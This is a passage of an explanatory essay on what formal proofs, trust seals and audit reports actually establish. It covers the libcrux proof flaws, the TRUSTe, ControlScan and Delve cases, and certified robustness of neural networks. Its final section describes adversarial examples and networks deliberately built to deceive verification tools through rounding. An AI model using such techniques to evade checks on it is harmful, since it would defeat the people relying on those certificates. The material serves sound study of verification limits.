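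> (3329 × *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, with any fraction dropped

Adding half of the divisor before dropping the fraction rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The specification in libcrux added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329. That is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and somebody had evidently used it for both directions. The results differ widely:

| Bits (*d*) | Compressed number | libcrux specification | Standard |
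|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The program that people ran was correct, and only the specification was wrong. A correct program doesn't match a wrong definition, so a real attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that even a complete set of proofs would have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The error survived for 18 months because the build process accepted the proof connecting the program to the specification without checking it. Symbolic Software also overstates the error when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input. They do for most settings, but with *d* = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

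One routine reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. Its proof relied on a lemma, or smaller supporting statement, that every such number fits in one bit. A developer had apparently copied the lemma from the routine for one-bit numbers and not changed the 1 to a 12. No proof checker would accept this lemma, but the default build skipped modules marked as slow and assumed their proofs were correct. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automatic run that turned on the full check.

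The project's status page listed this module's correctness as proved, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", a mode in which F* accepts statements without proving them. Bhargavan wrote that the code has to pass verification again before the team merges any change. That statement and the comment could both be accurate if the automatic run skipped the slow modules and still reported success, in which case the label may have misled the project's own developers.

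In the first two cases the program was correct and the specification was wrong. In the third, Symbolic Software reports a false lemma but no false output. All three cases are therefore consistent with Bhargavan's statement, if "verified code" means the code that runs. The label "formally verified" was still wrong, because it means that a proof exists and that a machine has checked it, and neither was true for these modules.

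Symbolic Software's own conduct also deserves some scepticism. It sells cryptographic audits, and the dispute became personal after Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed repairs, which it says Cryspen's chief executive later merged under his own name. In its first post, Symbolic Software paraphrases Cryspen's marketing as "free of bugs", then later quotes the phrase as Cryspen's claim without showing where it appeared. The technical claims are easier to trust than the tone because anyone can check the file and line cited for each one.

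### Five ways to fail, and Amazon's library

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen vulnerabilities into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises. The table pairs each type with a matching defect.

| Type of failure | Example from Cryspen's libraries |
|---|---|
| Special processor instructions behave differently from their model | Different keys on different computers |
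| Code that calls the proved algorithms leaves out a check | Nonces that repeat after 4.3 billion messages |
| The specification omits a rule that real uses need | Each valid signature has a second valid form, which Bitcoin's rules forbid |
| Code that joins the proved parts is wrong | A key-generation step comes before hashing when it belongs after, which costs 5 of 256 bits |
| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The constant 1,664 |

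These failures vary a lot in seriousness. A key with 251 unpredictable bits is still far too hard to find by search. The worst failure in practice was an inconsistency in byte order between versions of the code, which stopped some Signal users from decrypting messages.

Kobeissi compares libcrux with the proved parts of AWS-LC, the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services, which were verified by a different method. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) explains that Amazon and the firm Galois proved properties of the C and assembly code that Amazon uses, without changing it. Their tool works out symbolically what the code computes and compares the result with the specification, which is feasible because most cryptographic code runs for a limited number of steps.

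All five types of failure also occurred in Amazon's project. According to Red Sky Alliance, the differences are in how Amazon handles them. Amazon says that its proofs cover parts of the library, runs them automatically after every change, and keeps a machine-readable list of what it has proved for which processors. This practice lets outsiders find out what the label covers, but better records don't guarantee better proofs. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), a conference talk, describes a case in mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code that Amazon's library uses, in which the chosen verification approach failed to catch a problem.

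Kobeissi also suggests a four-step review that needs only a text editor and simple command-line tools. A reviewer looks for code that the proofs skip, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the checker runs, and compares the public claims with the build settings. A reviewer would have found the 1,664 error in the second step and the false lemma in the third.

Criticism of Cryspen's products continued after February. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), on the protocol that secures web connections, brought the firm's total to sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. The paper's thirteen vulnerabilities concern only two of those projects. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post on flyingpenguin, a blog that strongly sides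 with Kobeissi. Some technical repairs may be on the way. *The Verification Facade* had argued that fixing two of hax's gaps would require a different way of extracting the Rust code, such as the tool Aeneas. By October 2026, hax had a new version that uses Aeneas.

### How often do the proved parts fail?

Much of the evidence favours verification. According to Bhargavan, HACL* had two errors in its specifications in nine years of use, and its other bugs were mostly in connecting code written in C. The library has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of connecting code. Even three bugs in the connecting code would be one per 600 lines, compared with one specification error per 67,500 lines of generated code. Bhargavan has a stake in the method, but these figures are hard to explain unless the proofs removed most of the bugs that 135,000 lines would otherwise contain.

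Fonseca and colleagues offer more independent support. None of the 16 bugs they found was in the distributed protocols, which the proofs covered and which are notoriously easy to get wrong.

Libcrux has also done well in testing. In *cross checking post quantum kem part 3*, bshastry compared its ML-KEM code with mlkem-native and Google's BoringSSL in 77.7 million checks and found no differences in their results. The tests reached only about 60% of libcrux's ML-KEM code, largely because they used only one of the standard's three key sizes. All three libraries passed, so the result doesn't separate the effect of proofs from that of careful programming. Signal uses C code translated automatically from libcrux, and the proofs don't cover that translation, as bshastry points out in *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*.

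The claim that verified code has no bugs also needs care because of how bugs are classified. If a checker has really confirmed a proof and the program still misbehaves, the specification must be wrong or there must be a fault elsewhere in the chain, so the bug is not counted against the verified code, whoever does the classifying. A clean record for verified code shows that the proofs are real, which is worth knowing after the episode with the skipped modules, but it doesn't measure how often the whole library fails. Users who depend on the whole library need that rate, and nobody has published it for verified and ordinary libraries of similar age and use.

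Good proofs would raise the share of vulnerabilities found outside the verified code, just as good audits raise the share of thefts that happen outside their scope. So the fact that nine of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities were outside the verified code doesn't show that the proofs covered the wrong code. The share of code that is verified is more informative, and flyingpenguin claims that only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code has machine-checked proofs. This figure needs confirmation from a less partisan source. If it is about right, the tagline "formally verified" describes somewhat more than half of one of the library's main components.

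### What a proof gives its users

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish several meanings of "secure". Experts who prove a system secure usually mean that it withstands attackers with certain stated abilities, but the two argue that non-experts take it to mean the system withstands all possible attacks. Their evidence is a February 2018 Google search about seL4, a small operating-system core with a well-known correctness proof. The search listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 along with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". This is a crude measure because it also counts pages that deny such claims. The project's own FAQ explains why the proofs do not guarantee such things.

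They conclude that a proof is a guarantee with conditions, and they compare the list of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. A proof is useful mainly because it tells a reviewer where to look. Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, said that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", leaving an attacker to go after the rest. This greatly helps an expert with limited time. A reviewer who spread 20 days evenly over HACL*'s generated and connecting code would spend about six hours (at 24 hours a day) on the part where most of the bugs were. The proofs make it reasonable to spend nearly all 20 days there.

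Ordinary users don't review anything themselves, so they benefit from a proof only if somebody has read its assumptions and checked that they hold for the system in use. Some projects make that easier by stating their assumptions. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide*, for the cryptographic software Jolt, lists what Jolt's proofs take for granted. It also says that anyone making a claim about a released program must check the final executable, which the Jolt project itself has not done.

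Even experts can find it hard to understand what has been proved. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. AI systems can now write millions of lines of proof, which a checker can confirm without anyone reading them. People still need to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs, because an error in them like the 1,664 could pass every automatic check if the code contained the same mistake.

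## Who buys trust seals, and what do the issuers check?

A trust seal is for people who can't or won't inspect the checking behind it, such as a shopper paying on an unfamiliar website. The shopper depends on the issuer to turn bad sites away, but Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, points out that an issuer earns a fee when it certifies a site and nothing when it refuses one. Edelman, an economist then at Harvard Business School, also compared sites with and without seals, and found that sites with the best-known seal of the time deserved less trust than sites without it.

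### How an easy seal attracts the wrong sellers

When a seal is easy to get, less trustworthy sellers are the most eager to buy it. This is called adverse selection. Suppose 900 online shops are honest and 100 take money without delivering the goods. Any shop can buy a seal for $1,000 a year, and the issuer checks nothing.

1. Shoppers can't see what a shop did to get its seal, so they buy a little more from any shop that has one.
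2. Most honest shops have regular customers who would come back anyway. The seal would bring them less than $1,000 in extra profit, so only 90 of the newest honest shops buy it.
3. Dishonest shops have no regular customers and need a constant supply of strangers. For 60 of the 100, the seal earns more than it costs.
4. Of the 150 shops with a seal, 60 (40%) are dishonest, compared with 40 of the 850 shops without one (about 5%).

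If the issuer starts checking and refuses 30 of the 60 dishonest applicants, 30 of the 120 shops that still get a seal (25%) are dishonest, compared with 10% of all shops. The issuer has to refuse 50 of the 60 to bring the rate among sealed shops down to 10%.

As with audits, a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Edelman also derives this condition from Bayes' rule. For each kind of site, the likelihood of having a seal is the share of sites that apply multiplied by the share of applicants the issuer accepts. Even a fairly careful issuer can end up with members that are less trustworthy than the average site if untrustworthy sites are much more likely to apply.

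In theory, a useless seal should disappear, because shoppers would learn to ignore it and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it may survive because some shoppers never learn, or because they learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that had it years ago. If slow learning is the reason, a seal's early members should be trustworthy and its later ones less so.

### Edelman's test of TRUSTe

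TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit organisation that certified websites' privacy practices, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. To find out how certified sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.)

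Using a large American internet provider's data, he took about half a million of the most popular websites and compared those with a seal to those without. He did the same for BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about businesses.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
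| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were 2.2 times as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Only 50 untrustworthy sites had the seal, so sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.9. For a shopper with no other information, the seal was a small reason for caution, although about 95% of the sites displaying it were trustworthy.

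Other differences between the sites might explain the gap, so Edelman also ran a regression that controlled for popularity and whether a site's address ended in .com or .org. The seal still predicted a lower chance of being trustworthy. But TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways than simple pages can, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads. The seal's effect was still negative and unlikely to be due to chance, but about half as large. For a very popular site, his figures imply a chance of being untrustworthy of roughly 7% with the seal and 5% without it. The fairest comparison therefore gives a ratio of about 1.5, and part of the headline gap comes from the kind of site that buys a seal.

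BBBOnline's members did better than average, but the evidence is thin. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman writes that BBBOnline's result also holds among more complicated sites, but the figure he prints for them is negative, which would make the seal a bad sign there too. This is probably a misprint. Taken literally, the figure implies that about 11% of BBBOnline's complicated sites were untrustworthy. Since only three members were untrustworthy in total, fewer than 30 could then have had a form or a download, which is hard to believe of sites that wanted a privacy seal.

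TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time, as the slow-learning explanation predicts. By SiteAdvisor's measure, none of its 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures cover all members, while the 5.4% covers only those on the list of popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he applied recent ratings to the old membership lists. Dishonest sites that had closed by 2006 may be missing from those ratings, which would make the early members look more trustworthy than they were.

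### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings after he posted a draft in September 2006. It called its process rigorous because, on average, 12% of applicants were not certified and every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

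The 12% is compatible with Edelman's result. Suppose TRUSTe refused 12 of every 100 applicants and all 12 were untrustworthy. By Edelman's count, about 5 of the 88 it accepted were untrustworthy too. TRUSTe would then have caught 12 of 17 untrustworthy applicants, but its members would still have been twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy, because so many untrustworthy sites had applied.

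The required changes are a better argument for TRUSTe. A seal can improve the sites that buy it even if they remain worse than average. Edelman compared sites with each other, not with their own earlier behaviour, so his test can't detect such an improvement.

TRUSTe's rules did not restrict software downloads or the amount of email a site could send. Maxmoolah, a site offering "free" gifts, could send 485 messages a week to a single address without breaking those rules. TRUSTe could therefore certify such a site without ignoring its own standards, but shoppers who thought the seal vouched for decent behaviour were mistaken. BBBOnline's rules did not restrict downloads or email either, yet its members did well in SiteAdvisor's tests. BBBOnline examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. This closer examination may have kept out sites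 that would have misbehaved in ways the rules didn't mention.

TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had named. It said that two of them, Maxmoolah and the advertising software company Direct Revenue, had left the programme. It would soon test a third, Webhancer, under a new scheme for software, and it had listed the fourth, FunWebProducts, as a member by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that some of the sites listed by mistake had been on the list for 17 months or more. Shoppers who checked the public register would also have been misled.

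Edelman also criticised TRUSTe's enforcement. He cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years, and he counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to require a change from a member. TRUSTe claims in its post that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the removal of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued. But in a comment under the post, Carolyn Hodge of TRUSTe wrote that some companies had left the programme "because Ben pointed out" problems, which supports Edelman's view that outsiders were doing the checking.

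### What the security scanners missed

Edelman tested privacy seals. Other issuers sell security seals and regularly scan their customers' sites for flaws an attacker could use. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues examined ten of these issuers in *Clubbing Seals* (2014), which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. They found 8,302 sites with such a seal, more than a third of them shops.

They matched 2,238 of these sites with unsealed sites of the same kind and similar popularity, then checked each for nine outward signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed by more than chance would explain. The sealed sites protected their cookies more often (42% against 30%), but the unsealed sites did better on the other two. Seal buyers seem to have been about as careful as everyone else, so this isn't adverse selection like Edelman's. But a shopper couldn't judge a site's general care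 from its seal.

The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them. Nine agreed, and the researchers spent up to eight hours on each. They found severe flaws in seven, such as ways to run code in a visitor's browser or send commands to the site's database. Three of the four shops let the researchers set their own prices when ordering goods. The tests show that a site can have severe flaws and keep its seal. They don't show that sealed sites are worse than others, because nine volunteers are a small and unusual sample and the researchers didn't attack any unsealed sites for comparison.

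The cleanest test was a fake shop with twelve deliberate flaws. The researchers tried to buy seals for it and got scans from eight issuers:

| Issuers | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|
| Two | None |
| Three | 25% to 27% |
| Two | 33% |
| One | 45% |

The percentages exclude the hidden malware for issuers that didn't claim to look for it. The two issuers that found nothing approved the shop immediately. In his own account of the study (tom.vg, 2014), Van Goethem explains that one had only checked which network ports were open, and the other had run a very basic scan unsuited to testing a shop. Three commercial scanning tools, which an attacker could also buy, found between 45% and 55%.

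Buying more seals would have helped only up to a point, because the eight issuers together found only eight of the twelve flaws. Their scanners had shared blind spots, which limit the value of repeated checks, as they do when several auditors review the same code. The researchers don't reveal which issuer got which score, so buyers can't tell whether the more expensive seals came with better scans.

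A security seal can also help an attacker find vulnerable sites. Most issuers make the seal invisible if the client doesn't repair a flaw within a few days, so visitors see what looks like an ordinary site without a seal. But an attacker can download the image every day and notice when it goes blank. Over two months, the researchers saw seals disappear or reappear on 333 sites, and for about 100 of them the issuer's public status page strongly suggested that the cause was a flaw. An attacker could also get the details of the flaw by signing up for a free trial and passing the issuer's scan through to the victim's site.

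### Seals for sites that had failed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has brought two cases that show how much a seal's wording can differ from the work behind it. One was against ControlScan, which had offered a range of seals since 2005. The table is based on the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), which alleges that this mismatch occurred with ControlScan's seals "in many instances".

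| Seal | What visitors read | What ControlScan allegedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Their personal information was safe with the site | Checked the business's address, ownership and web registration |
| Privacy Protected | ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy policy and practices | Confirmed that the site had posted a privacy policy |
| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan had reviewed the privacy policy, and the site was working towards the stricter seal | Gave the seal to sites that had not posted a privacy policy |
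| Registered Member | The site was working towards the card industry's security standard | Gave the seal to sites that had failed a security scan, without checking whether they were fixing the problem |

ControlScan introduced two seals in 2007 for sites that had failed to qualify for a better one. A site with a known severe flaw could still display a badge with a prize ribbon on it, so ControlScan lost no customers by refusing them the better seal. The seals also showed the current date, even on sites that ControlScan scanned only weekly or never checked again.

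According to the FTC, ControlScan's settlement required it to have its clients take the seals down. The court suspended a $750,000 judgment because ControlScan couldn't pay, and the founder gave up $102,000 in a separate agreement. Neither agreement was an admission of breaking the law, so the details in the table remain allegations. Some are easy to check, though, because the complaint reproduces the wording of the seals and their pop-up windows.

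Words such as "reviewed" and "member" describe something that happened to a site without giving the result. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a similar problem with the terminals into which British shoppers type their card PINs. The banking industry presented terminals as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products. Under that standard, a laboratory evaluates a product and a national authority then decides whether to certify it. The terminals had not been certified. A product that fails its evaluation has still been "evaluated", but few people outside the industry would know that the word doesn't mean "certified".

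### TRUSTe's missing reviews

The FTC's other case was against TRUSTe, eight years after TRUSTe's dispute with Edelman. TRUSTe's rules required every certified company to be recertified each year. The FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* alleges that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 and told its clients, but it kept recertifying some whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. A few kept that wording until late 2013.

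If TRUSTe had kept the 1,554 members it had in January 2006, about 10,900 reviews would have fallen due over seven years, and a thousand missed reviews would be about one in eleven. The real proportion depends on how many members it had later and how far the number missed exceeded 1,000. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), and its chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated. But Babel conceded the main point when he said that "the vast majority" had a review every other year, according to the Associated Press' *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (2014), since the rules required one every year.

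The FTC (2015) voted 5–0 to approve the final order, which made TRUSTe pay $200,000, a small amount for a company whose clients included large websites. The order barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and from supplying other companies with misleading wording. The FTC (2014) also told other businesses that seals are especially persuasive for "credence claims", which buyers can't check for themselves even after the purchase. For example, shoppers rarely find out who sold their email address.

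### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a similar dispute arose over certificates that companies show to each other. Before a business buys software that will hold its data, it often asks the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security measures. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that it says helps companies get these reports much faster.

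In March 2026 an anonymous, self-described Delve customer accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The accusations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. Of the 494 SOC 2 drafts, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. Some drafts had test results and a final verdict before the client had filled in a description of its company.

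Many companies use the same security measures and reports of this kind follow templates, so identical descriptions prove little, but identical results are harder to explain. In all 259 reports that covered a period of operation, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customer in three months, the chance that all 259 would lose none is about two in a million. All 259 reports also included a control requiring insurance against cyberattacks, and the conclusion given for that control was unrelated to insurance.

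This is strong evidence that the conclusions in the drafts came from a template. It doesn't prove that the signed reports were fraudulent, because an auditor could have replaced the template's text after doing real tests. According to deepdelver, audit firms signed the reports without genuine checking. Comparing the signed reports with the drafts and the auditors' own test records would settle whether that is true.

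Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that their reports were valid, but he acknowledged that a document linking to draft reports had become public through human error. The founders later described a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, and Kaushik said that the posts contained fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, one of Delve's backers, removed the company from its programme, which Delve's other founder described as "parting ways". The removal suggests that Y Combinator lost confidence in Delve, but it doesn't establish fraud. Delve also offered all its customers free repeat audits from April 2026, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). The offer doesn't show whether the original reports were sound, since Delve might have made it either to reassure customers or to replace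 bad reports.

deepdelver's account also describes the buyer's side. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client threatened to go to a competitor. The client then adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate, and it admits to winning business on the strength of a web page that listed measures it had never taken. Many of its own customers never opened the SOC 2 report, but stricter ones asked for the evidence, and it lost several deals as a result. This is one anonymous account by someone with a grievance, but the author gains little by admitting their own company's part in it.

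Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary that treats the allegations as disputed, advises companies to ask what a SOC 2 report covers, when the testing took place and how independent the auditor was. It also advises them to be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents. Most readers of a report could ask the first three questions, but only someone with many reports could notice the pattern, so a customer of one supplier would probably have missed it.

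### When a seal carries information

A seal separates good sellers from bad ones when it is harder to get for sellers who have something to hide. Raising the price doesn't make a seal more informative if every seller pays the same. In the invented example, doubling the fee to $2,000 would mostly drive away the new honest shops, which gain less from the seal than the dishonest ones do. TRUSTe and BBBOnline both charged large clients fees that could reach $7,000 or more a year, so price can't explain the difference between them. BBBOnline also required applicants to belong to their local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, which a fraudster can't easily buy.

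Edelman suggests making issuers liable for careless certifications, which would give them a reason to refuse bad applicants. TRUSTe, by contrast, told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

Thorough checking is also expensive for the issuer. BBBOnline's privacy programme issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and eventually closed to new ones. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, for reliability, had about 50,000 members and looser checks, and Edelman found its members somewhat less trustworthy. A seal common enough for shoppers to recognise may therefore be one that few applicants fail.

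An issuer's refusal rate is useful only alongside some measure of who applies. By Edelman's figures, TRUSTe would have had to refuse another 28 of its 50 untrustworthy members just for its membership to be as trustworthy as the rest of the web. An issuer could show directly how its members compare by publishing their results in outside tests. As a cheaper measure, Edelman proposes that regulators collect and publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

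Regular rechecking matters because sites change after they get a seal. Suppose that 1% of sound sites turn bad each month, and that every recheck finds and removes all the bad ones. At a typical moment, about 6% of the sites displaying the seal are bad if checks are yearly, and about 11% if they happen every other year. Visitors can allow for this if the seal shows the date of the last real check, which ControlScan's daily date stamp hid.

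Finally, visitors need to find out when an issuer withdraws a seal. Some issuers make the seal invisible, which spares their clients embarrassment but leaves shoppers unable to tell a site that failed last week from one that never applied. Van Goethem and colleagues found that attackers can already spot the failed sites by watching for blank images, which weakens any argument that a public notice would guide attackers to them. For now, hiding the seal mainly keeps the failure from customers.

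## What does a proof about an AI model or its output establish?

Anyone with the right software can recheck a formal proof, whereas a shopper has to rely on the company behind a trust seal. Some researchers use such proofs to establish a property of an AI model itself, usually that small changes to an input won't change its answer. Others use a proof checker to confirm work that a model has produced, mostly in mathematics. Either kind of proof can be valid and still establish much less than a reader would expect from the words "verified AI".

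### A certificate for one photograph

A neural network turns an input into an answer by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control this arithmetic, called parameters, come from training. Networks that classify images have a well-known weakness. Someone can alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice and still make the network answer "truck" instead of "cat". Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Certified robustness is a proof that there is no adversarial example close to a given input. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a distance ε:

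> For every *x′* within distance ε of *x*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If distance is the largest change to any one number, and ε is a single step, such as from 117 to 118, then each number can go up, go down or stay the same. Up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures therefore lie within ε of the original. That number has 1,466 digits, so nobody can test them all.

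A proof can cover all the altered versions of the photograph together. Suppose a simple network calculates the lead of "cat" over "dog" by multiplying each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers by a weight and adding the results. For this photograph the lead is 2.0, and the sizes of the weights add up to 1.2. If every number moves one step in its worst direction, the lead falls from 2.0 to 0.8, and "cat" still wins. The same calculation for the other eight classes completes the certificate. If each number could move two steps, the lead could fall by 2.4, and the proof would fail.

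Real networks have many layers, and a verification tool has to calculate the range of values each layer can produce. These ranges tend to be too wide. If a value *v* lies between 0 and 1, a tool that treats the two terms of *v* − *v* as unrelated will put the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better tools track more of the relationships between values and split hard problems into cases until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. A missing certificate can therefore mean either that the network isn't robust or that the tool failed to find a proof.

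Another method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any network. The software adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which that answer can't change:

> *r* = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, *p*₁ is the least share of copies that the winning answer could have, *p*₂ is the greatest share that the runner-up could have, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, *r* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The colour values now run from 0 to 1, and *r* is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds only at a stated level of confidence. It applies to the version that takes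 a vote among noisy copies, not to the original network.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate doesn't cover inputs further away, and distance often doesn't match how noticeable a change is to a person. A straight-line distance of 0.64 allows one colour value to change by 163 steps out of 255, which would leave a visible dot. Changing every value by three steps, which hardly anyone would see, gives a distance of about 0.65, which is outside the guarantee. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the left can change thousands of values by far more than three steps. Cullen and colleagues prove a general rule for converting a certificate from one measure of distance to another, and for pictures of this size the conversion can shrink the guaranteed distance by a factor of 55.

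The formula also doesn't require *f*(*x*) to be right. A network that answers "cat" to everything is certified for every picture at every distance. If an attacker has already altered a photograph enough to move it well into the "truck" region, the software will certify "truck".

Many harms don't depend on the distance between inputs. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character, so a medical chatbot certified to give the same answer after any one-character change could be dangerous because it would respond to both doses in the same way. A certificate also can't show that the people running a classifier use it for a good purpose.

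Finally, each certificate of this kind covers only one input. A developer who calls a model "certifiably robust" has usually certified some share of the pictures in a test set, and certifying a customer's photograph requires a new calculation. Cullen and colleagues describe an alternative, global robustness, in which no two inputs within ε of each other can receive different answers. The network achieves this by declining to answer near the border between two classes.

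### The network on paper and the network in the computer

Proofs about networks mostly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

> (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
>
> (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both results are 1. Somebody could build a network that contains this sum, behaves well when the result is 1 and misbehaves when it is 0. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would cover only the good behaviour, but a computer that added in the first order would get 0, and the network would misbehave.

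In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic. These networks misled every verification tool the researchers tested. The tools' proofs allowed for rounding in their own calculations, but not for how another computer would run the network. Szász and colleagues argue that a proof about the network as it actually runs would take much more computation.

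The networks were designed to deceive, so the result doesn't show how often a certificate fails for an honestly trained network. In an honestly trained network, rounding should rarely matter except for inputs very close to where the network's answer changes. The danger is greater for someone who downloads both the network and its certificate from a stranger.

Rounding also complicates comparisons of these tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the annual competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and the judges could in principle count both as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the original conditions exactly, and the judges recalculate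 the output with a fixed version of one program on an ordinary processor. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns its tool points but no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may come out differently in other software.

### How large a network can be verified?

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Each earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. The tasks include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some VGG-16 tasks let a single pixel change, and others, which are much harder, let all 150,528 colour values change. A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to what anyone can prove about it. VGG-16 being on the task list also doesn't mean that a tool solved every VGG-16 task.

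The competition includes two transformers, much smaller versions of the type of network behind today's language models. They classify CIFAR-10 pictures and have two and three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component so that the tools would have a chance. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of pictures correctly, so if a tool certified every picture, roughly two in five certificates would be for wrong answers. The distance is the single step used in the earlier example, and each tool gets 100 seconds per picture. The designers removed pictures that a basic method could already certify and those for which they found an adversarial example, so scores on this test aren't success rates for ordinary photographs.

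Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Verification tools work on much smaller networks than large language models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as the image classifier VGG-16. If a company calls a large language model "formally verified", a reader should ask which part of the product the proof covers.

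A useful proof is more likely for small networks with a technical job. The aerospace company Collins supplied three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some tasks require a proof that the estimate stays within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in stated ranges. An engineer can read this specification and judge whether it matters, which is much harder when the specification is based on the distance between photographs.

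### Can certificates make AI less secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness, as researchers now present it, may harm security. A company that believes it has a guarantee may neglect its other protections. Certificates can also help an attacker. If a certificate rules out successful attacks within a distance of 0.64 from a picture, an attacker who sees that number knows to search only farther away. Cullen and colleagues call the likely result "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much.

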